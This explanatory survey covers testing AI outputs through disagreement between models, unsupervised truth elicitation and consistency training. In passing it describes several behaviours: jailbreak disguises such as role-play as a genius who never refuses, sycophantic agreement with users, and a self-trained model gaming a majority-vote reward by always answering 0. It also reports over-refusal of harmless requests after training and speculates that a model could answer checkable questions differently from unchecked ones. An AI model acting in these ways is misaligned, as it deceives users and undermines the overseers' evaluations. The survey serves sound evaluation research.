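Programs give clearer evidence than multiple-choice questions because a tester can run them on a million inputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) applies McKeeman's differential testing to programs that a model writes from the same description.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-launch experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports 1,255 such inputs for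 the students' programs, compared with 127 expected.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is enough. A program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8. Changing the model or the language didn't prevent the mistake, and 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

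Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 inputs to 131. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the average without voting, and almost any vote would overrule it. The median number of failures was zero both with and without voting.

As with the students' programs, running all 48 together would have exposed every failure as a disagreement. Since 27 of them never failed, the majority would also have been right each time.

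In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 mostly older or smaller models on 224 programming problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

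The number of failure patterns overstated the number of distinct faults. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. These programs used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

In this study, programs from stronger models had failures less similar to those of other models' programs, which seems to contradict the results above. The choice of models may partly explain this. A strong model avoids the simple mistakes that weak models share, so its remaining failures differ from theirs. The correlation of 0.07 between leading and small judges is consistent with this. Strong models may still resemble each other, and this study left out the largest ones.

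### What a panel's agreement is worth

The usual case for a panel of models is that one can catch what another misses. Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence n judges provide if their errors have an average correlation ρ:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models, with a correlation of 0.56, are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

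Suppose two of those leading models are each wrong on 8% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of the pairs, but a correlation of 0.56 raises this to about 4.8%. Since there are only two possible answers, the models always agree when both are wrong. When they agree, they are therefore wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.75% if their errors were independent. Agreement from a second model thus reduces the risk of error from 8% to about 5%, which is useful but far from proof that the answer is correct.

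A more varied panel provides more independent evidence, but its majority vote isn't always more accurate. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled n_eff from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about response safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The labels in that dataset are human preferences, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements about values.

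In a majority vote, weak models can outvote a strong one. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that mixing models of unequal quality usually made a vote less accurate than its best member. Among models of similar quality, a varied panel beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

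A company that only wants the best answer should first check whether one strong model does better than its panel of models. A tester looking for errors has a better reason to include varied models, because one dissenting answer is enough to flag a possible error.

### Finding what every model misses

It is tempting to estimate how often all the models on a panel are wrong together from the correlations between pairs of them, but Chen proves that this is impossible for three or more. Here is a small example with three models, A, B and C, on two sets of four questions:

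| Question | Models that are wrong, first set | Models that are wrong, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both sets, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first set and on none in the second.

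Measuring how often all models fail on the same problem requires grading some answers. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A standard estimate from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. No vote or system that picks one model's answer could score above 94.8% on this set.

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures shared by every model, because with enough models at least one usually guesses right. On each of 130 multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models was right. When 79 questions from the same test were asked without options, there were 10 (12.7%) that every model got wrong. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

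*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) applies a similar approach to cancer treatment. It counts how many of nine models get each of 2,005 items right, then adds models to a group one at a time to see how many more items the group covers. Coverage may stop growing because the models all give the same answers, in which case they may just be redundant. If it stops growing even though they often differ, they share a blind spot.

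A tester can combine ordinary differential testing with expert checks on a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. Suppose several models answer 10,000 questions and all agree on 9,000. Checking the 1,000 disagreements will find many errors, but none of those among the 9,000. So the tester also has experts check 300 of the agreed answers. If six are wrong (2%), the models share about 180 errors, with a plausible range of roughly 70 to 390. If none are wrong, the models probably share fewer than 90. The experts have to work without help from the models, or they may approve the same mistakes.

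## What happens when models are trained to be consistent (2022–2026)

Consistency checks don't require experts or labels, so several groups have trained models to pass them. True statements never contradict each other, so a model rewarded for avoiding contradictions might learn to give true answers, even on subjects where nobody can grade them.

True answers must be consistent with each other, but a set of false answers can be consistent too. Suppose a model says that the French Revolution began in 1799, the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1825, and the European revolutions of 1848 took place in 1858. Each date is ten years late, but the order of the events and the gaps between them are correct, so the answers pass any check that compares them only with each other. Training on such checks therefore wouldn't correct the dates. Something else has to make the model favor true answers over consistent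 false ones.

### A search for truth inside the model

A language model can write something false even when its internal calculations contain the right answer, for example because it imitates a common misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read the answer directly from the model's *activations*, the numbers that its neurons produce as it processes a text. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, has four steps:

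1. It turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. It runs both statements through the model and records the activations.
3. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". This removes most of the difference due to the words themselves.
4. It trains a *probe*, which multiplies the activations by weights, adds them up, and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. The language model itself doesn't change.

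The probe learns without labels. Let p⁺ be the probability it gives to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" statement. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the negation check from the section on forecasters. A probe could satisfy it by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless it gives one of the two statements a probability near 0.

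| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers with the same perfect loss, so the method can separate the statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the more accurate one, which requires labels, but only for that one choice. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could be used to identify the true group without labels.

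They tested six models on ten datasets where guessing would be right half the time. Across the five models that had not been trained on most of the datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Misleading prompts also seemed to affect the probe less. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers in it.

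One of the paper's comparisons suggests that consistency contributed little. A simpler method does not use the consistency loss and finds the direction in which the activations of paired statements differ most. It was right 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than the method trained with the loss.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the loss perfectly.

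The proof is short. Pick any feature, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" statement the probability h and the "No" statement the probability 1 − h. The first term of the loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

The second term, min(h, 1 − h)², is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. So a probe that counts letters gets the same loss of 0 as one that always recognises the truth.

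Training may not find the letter-counting probe, because a probe can only use a weighted sum of the activations, and the number of letters may not be recoverable that way. The theorem shows that the loss can't select the truth. The outcome depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The altered prompts introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random after each review. The probes classified the reviews well without these additions, but with them they predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the researchers instead added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, many of the probes likewise learned to detect the added word,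 and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

(The Alice result has a duller explanation, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Each prompt also ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probe may only have detected whether the two labels matched.)

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency checks would be enough, because a language model has to represent what many different people believe in order to predict what they write. A well-informed astrologer's beliefs about the planets, for example, can obey every law of logic. A stricter test would rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but it might not rule out the astrologer's beliefs.

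### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe *internal coherence maximization*, a method that searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The second requirement narrows down the possible answers much more than the first. The method starts with a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant.

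They give an example with four claims to label true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false. Exactly one of claims 1 and 2 must be true, and exactly one of claims 3 and 4, which leaves four possible labelings. Of these, "false, true, false, true" scores highest, because a model that has learned what "harmless" means will predict that claim 4 is true if claim 2 is.

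For a set of examples x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …, the score is

U = α Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

P is the probability that the model assigns to a label given the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck early. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

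The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of models trained on supplied labels, and with contrast-consistent search:

| Task | Supplied labels | Labels from the search | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking arithmetic solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
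| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not tested |

The supplied labels for choosing replies came from individual crowd workers, which helps explain how a method that used no labels could beat them. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true. They reran the search on files with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

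They also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, so the scores could fail to reflect mistakes that it shares with the assistant.

The method fails when the intended concept isn't salient to the model. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only to pick the better poem. The search did no better than chance. Its labels could be perfectly consistent with one another and still reflect a different preference.

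Wen and colleagues also tried removing the ban on contradictions. This made the results only moderately worse for the misconceptions, but for the choice between replies, the search almost always gave every example the same label. They concluded that most of the method's success comes from how well the labels predict each other, and that the ban mainly prevents such uniform labelling.

So the information about what is true or helpful comes mostly from the text the model learned from. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point. It treats coherence as the probability the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers, and describes the complete process as semi-supervised.

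This source of information can also mislead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods on data where something other than truth was likely to stand out. One dataset contained political claims labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the claims were accurate, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on contested political opinions as on arithmetic. To save money, the researchers replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a substitute that had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work, but the full search might do better.

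Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use. People would use these methods because they have no labels, and without labels they couldn't tell that the model had sorted claims by politics.

### Giving the same answer to an altered prompt

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing a distraction as it would to the plain prompt. It assumes that the model already behaves well on the plain prompt, so its goal is more modest than finding the truth. One common distraction is the user's opinion, since models often flatter users by agreeing with them, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

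Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer multiple-choice questions. They then added a sentence to the questions in which the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to give its original response. This training doesn't require correct answers because it uses the model's own responses as targets.

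They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pointed to it. A control model had extra training on its own answers to plain prompts. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| What points to the wrong answer | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests it (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| An earlier example has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
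| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact mentions it | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The prompt contains a bad argument for it | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Average of eight untrained distractions | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one distraction reduced its effect by 86%, and reduced the effect of the eight others by an average of 37%. Part of that came from the extra training itself, but compared with the control, the average effect of the untrained distractions still fell by a little under 30%.

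The training didn't reduce every kind of inconsistency. When the researchers asked each question in ten wordings, the entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before the training and 1.10 bits after it, so the model had become no more consistent. The training also didn't make the model more accurate on plain questions, which it answered correctly 62.9% of the time before and 61.5% after.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to newer models and to *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. For example, a user might ask the model to play a genius who never refuses a question. They compared training on the model's written responses with training that made its activations similar for the plain and disguised prompts. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

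| Share of prompts | Before | Trained on responses | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, first dataset | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second dataset | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, first dataset | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, second dataset | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| User's wrong suggestion resisted | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

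Training on responses stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. These requests looked dangerous, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than the table suggests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training data would fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

### Fixing an error in place

Consistency training copies whatever the model does with the plain prompt, including its mistakes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, warn that this can entrench bad behaviour. Irpan and colleagues also warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe. They avoided this by training only on requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised. That filter is an oracle, because it depends on a judgement that refusing is correct. That judgement is easy for a request for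 help making a bomb, but much harder when experts disagree about the right response.

On factual questions, a model trained to ignore users' suggestions may keep a wrong answer even when the user supplies the right one. For example, it may repeat the wrong dose for a medicine after a pharmacist mentions the correct dose in the prompt. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes this limit in its title. The training makes the model follow hints less often but doesn't teach it which hints deserve attention.

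An error can also become permanent when a model learns from its own majority vote. The model answers a problem many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this pushes the model towards always producing the answer it was already most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

Suppose a model works on 100 problems. On 70 of them, the correct answer is the most common and appears in 60% of its attempts. On the other 30, the correct answer appears in 30% of attempts, but one wrong answer appears in 50%. Its overall accuracy is

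0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%.

If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises sharply to 70% without any labels. But accuracy on the 30 difficult problems falls from 30% to 0, and the model's wrong answers to them now pass every repetition check.

Longer training can also destroy the initial gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on unseen problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of how this happens. A small model learned to answer 0 to every science problem, so its answers always agreed with each other. On a problem about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

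*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward of this kind it tested. Success depended on whether the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when such training is safe to use as unsettled. It argues for looking at whole batches of problems, since wrong votes may do little harm if they don't all push the model in the same direction.

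### What a pass is worth after training

A consistency check is useful evidence when right answers pass it more often than wrong ones. Training can remove that difference. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its answer survives a paraphrase for 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass, the share that are right is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82%.

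Now the developer trains the model on paraphrases. The pass rates rise to 99% for right answers and 95% for wrong ones, while its accuracy stays at 70%. Among the answers that pass, the share that are right is now

(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 71%.

Before the training, a passed consistency check raised a user's confidence in an answer from 70% to 82%. After the training, a pass raises that confidence by only one point. The model now passes nearly 98% of its checks instead of about 82%, so it looks more reliable, but its answers are no better. In the extreme case, the check can't fail, as with the forecaster that calculates the chance of no rain by subtracting the chance of rain from 100%.

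A failure means as much as before, provided the relation holds.

### Whether truth is easier to keep consistent

One hope is that a false account will be harder for a model to keep consistent than a true one. Among 100 statements, there are 4,950 pairs that could conflict, so a model that invents each false statement separately will probably contradict itself. But a model that dates every event ten years late can stay consistent without comparing any pairs, because it only has to add ten years to each correct date.

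In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much this difference matters while a model is learning by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

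Krestnikov then compared the probability that the model gave to the correct solution with the total for every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)).

A model that merely reproduced how often it had seen each solution would score 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
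| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models preferred the truth to random errors, but it showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. (The low scores in the middle column don't mean that the smaller models preferred errors, because they spread much of their probability over solutions that had never appeared in training. The scores in the last column are a little below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter.)

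Models with up to 3 billion parameters preferred the correct solution 55% of the time when the wrong solutions followed no predictable pattern, and 43% of the time when they followed a pattern the model could learn. The exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem. With that rule, the largest model in the table still preferred the correct solution 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov had expected models to favor the truth because it is simpler to describe, but two experiments designed to confirm this did not.

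The experiment used tiny models learning school mathematics, not a capable model that deliberately maintains a lie. Real text also contains many more facts that a false belief has to fit. For example, the claim that Waterloo was fought in 1825 conflicts with newspaper reports of the battle from 1815. These extra facts probably protect models from isolated errors, but much less from a popular myth, which comes with its own supporting stories, or from a mistake that most sources in a field repeat. The hope that truth is easier to keep consistent therefore seems reasonable for isolated errors but poorly supported for systematic ones.

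### Keeping some checks out of training

A developer can preserve the value of a consistency check by not training on it. The developer has to hold back entire relations rather than just some questions, because a model that has learned to make the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100% will do so on new questions too. For example, the developer could train a forecasting model on negation and paraphrase, while the tester uses only conditional probabilities.

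Chua and colleagues' experiment is the best example of this kind of test. The training helped less with the eight other distractions and not at all with paraphrases. Testing only the trained distraction would have missed this. Correcting ArbitrageForecaster's answers for negation also made it worse on some other checks. Chua and colleagues suggest more relations that could be used for training or testing, such as whether a model reasons the same way about two questions that depend on the same fact.

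Held-out checks become less reliable with repeated use. If a company trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the checks, it has selected for high scores on them, even though no version trained on them. The tester then needs new checks.

An adversarial search program could look for questions on which the trained model contradicts itself, as the genetic algorithm did with chess positions. This is a much harder test than a fixed list, because the search can move to whatever the training left out. But the program may also find questions to which the relation shouldn't apply, so someone has to check the strongest contradictions it finds. Once the developer trains the model on those failures, a pass on similar questions also loses its value as evidence.

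Neither approach would catch the model that dates everything ten years late if the checks only compare its answers with each other. To catch it, the tester has to include a question with a known answer, such as the date of a newspaper. A few such questions can expose a systematic error that thousands of internal comparisons would miss, but only if the model answers them the same way it answers questions nobody can check. It might not do so if it can tell the two kinds of question apart.
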